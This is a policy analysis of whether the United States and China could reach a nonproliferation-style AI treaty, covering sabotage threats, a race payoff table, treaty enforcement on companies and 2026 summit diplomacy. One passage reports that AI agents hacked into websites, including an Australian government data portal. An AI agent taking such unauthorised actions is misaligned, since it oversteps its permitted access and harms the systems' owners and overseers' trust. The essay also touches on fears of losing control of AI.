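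The saboteur would also need to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that countries cannot observe one another's progress towards superintelligence reliably enough to judge this. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre but not a better algorithm, and DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 chips. A government that relied on such images might miss a dangerous project or attack an ordinary commercial one by mistake.

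Even successful sabotage might only delay an AI project. The victim would probably have copies of its weights elsewhere, and it would hide its next project better, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could also start a much larger war, so a country leading in AI might go ahead anyway if it doubted that its rival would take that risk.

Threatening sabotage still has a clear advantage over the other proposals, because a follower can do it without the leader's consent, whereas a treaty needs the leader's signature. If the threat were credible, the leader might invite inspectors to prove that it was not attempting what its rivals feared. The strategy is therefore more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a permanent substitute for an agreement.

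### Why the leader and its followers might both refuse

The NPT froze a gap between countries that had the bomb and countries that did not. An AI treaty that froze the present gap would suit the United States and offer China little. A ceiling on training would favor China, because American companies would have to stop while Chinese ones caught up. However negotiators wrote the limits, one side would have a good reason to reject them.

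Ferguson thinks China should want limits now because it is behind and vulnerable to an American attack. He contrasts China with the Soviet Union, which refused to discuss limiting its missiles until it had caught up. His account of China's danger is reasonable, but the Soviet example supports the opposite prediction, that a country will resist limits while it is behind. China still behaves like the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons. According to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and it wants them to make large cuts before it accepts any limits.

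The leader is just as clearly reluctant. Ferguson quotes a policy paper from May in which Anthropic urged Washington to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In September, according to CBS News, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind.

A simple calculation shows when the leader might still accept a deal. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race and the follower has a 20 per cent chance. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, but the race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both, the figure Roussel and colleagues used. A deal would remove that risk and give each side half the prize, worth 0.5.

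| Value of a catastrophe to each side | What racing is worth to the leader | What racing is worth to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no worse than losing | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.38 | −0.13 |

The follower prefers the deal in every row. The leader prefers it only in the last, where a catastrophe is much worse than losing. In the first row, both sides would still do better than by racing if the leader took 0.7 and the follower 0.3. But the follower might reject a permanent 70–30 split out of pride or distrust, much as Stalin rejected Baruch's terms. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that neither side cheats. Still, it suggests that persuading the leader of the danger matters more than persuading the follower.

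### What could take the place of mutual vulnerability

According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean and see the benefit of restraint. A common fear of losing control of AI could help them see that benefit. Losing control would make each country vulnerable to its own technology as well as its rival's, and a lead would offer no protection. But governments would have to believe in the danger, and the evidence is less vivid than Hiroshima. Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that it was still "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

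The United States and China are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, which limits what either could do with a lead in AI. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, warns that AI is making it possible to track targets that survive by moving, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to car insurers combining data from a customer's phone to learn how and where that person drives. If he is right, AI could weaken the mutual vulnerability that made nuclear agreements possible. China has the smaller arsenal, so it would feel the effect sooner. It could respond by bargaining or by building more missiles, as it is already doing.

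The two countries can also hurt each other's industries. American companies need the rare earths that China refines, and Chinese companies want chips that the United States controls. This is closer to mutual vulnerability than to the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, but both governments are trying to escape their dependence. China is developing its own chips, and the United States wants other sources of rare earths, so neither will want a treaty that depends on the present balance lasting.

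Perhaps the most promising substitute is a shared interest in keeping a dangerous technology from everyone else, which the superpowers also had in 1968. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have a model that can help design a biological weapon. Ferguson proposes that the two countries use their dominance of advanced AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Claude Mythos. Since he wrote in June, Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can break into Firefox by itself, so negotiators would probably have to set a higher capability threshold.

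China would have to stop its companies from publishing weights above that line, and would want something in return. Chips are the obvious thing to offer, because Chinese companies give models away partly because they lack the computing power to serve foreign customers themselves. As in the NPT, one side would accept restraint in exchange for technology from the other. But the chips would also help China catch up, which US export restrictions are meant to prevent.

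### Could a treaty bind private companies?

Treaties bind governments, which must make their companies obey. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that this can work in a large commercial industry. Each member must outlaw chemical weapons for everyone on its territory, and international inspectors have made thousands of visits to private chemical plants. Companies can protect trade secrets by negotiating over what inspectors see. Only a few AI companies would need inspecting at first, but their secrets are worth more than most chemical recipes.

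The American government has shown that it can control a frontier company. In June, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone on the day it received a government order. So far, though, the government has mostly chosen not to use this power. Ferguson reports that in March the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. China's government would have less trouble imposing rules because it has close links with its technology companies.

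Ferguson also wants a binding agreement among the companies themselves to stop releasing more advanced models to the public. Competitors that agreed to withhold products might break competition law unless a government approved, and a single company outside the agreement could undermine it. The agreement would also restrict the release of models more than their development. Keeping the best models private would reduce misuse by criminals, but companies could still use them to speed up their own research, so the race between them would continue.

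### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese diplomats are working on something much smaller than an NPT for AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They promised a further exchange in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

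The channel could still be useful. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an article in which Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A working channel would at least let them try. But an investor quoted in the same report points out that its usefulness depends on what counts as an "incident" and who answers at each end. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled, and they needed another five years to finish the NPT.

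Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first referred to "any military decisions" and later to "major military actions". The second wording is narrower and would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets in a small battle. It is close to the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it covers more kinds of force.

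VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The word "involved" would also cover an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds. Four days after Washington tightened its chip controls, Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

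Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen that day for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. They met for about 70 minutes. Kang reports that the White House said afterwards that they had agreed to hold talks on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing nuclear risks. National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges* lists reform of the United Nations, fossil fuels and limits on the International Criminal Court as areas of cooperation, but not AI. "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," Trump said. The same may be true of advanced AI, which is a good argument for making an agreement early.

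But Trump opposes a global agreement on AI. He told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States rejected "any form of globalist regulation", although he admitted the technology had some bad elements, VOA reports. In September he had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). China is more willing to join international bodies and has founded its own, but it has not offered to limit the training of Chinese models.

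Britain is attempting a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign at a summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine while staying out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

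The compact does not require any country to give up its lead or stay behind permanently, so it would be easier to sign than an NPT for AI. For the same reason, it would do little to slow a race. Countries would give up some secrecy and get better warning of accidents. The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States could weaken the text. It could also ignore the final declaration, which would not be legally binding.

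Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best models, anyone will be able to download one as good as today's best well before the leaders meet.
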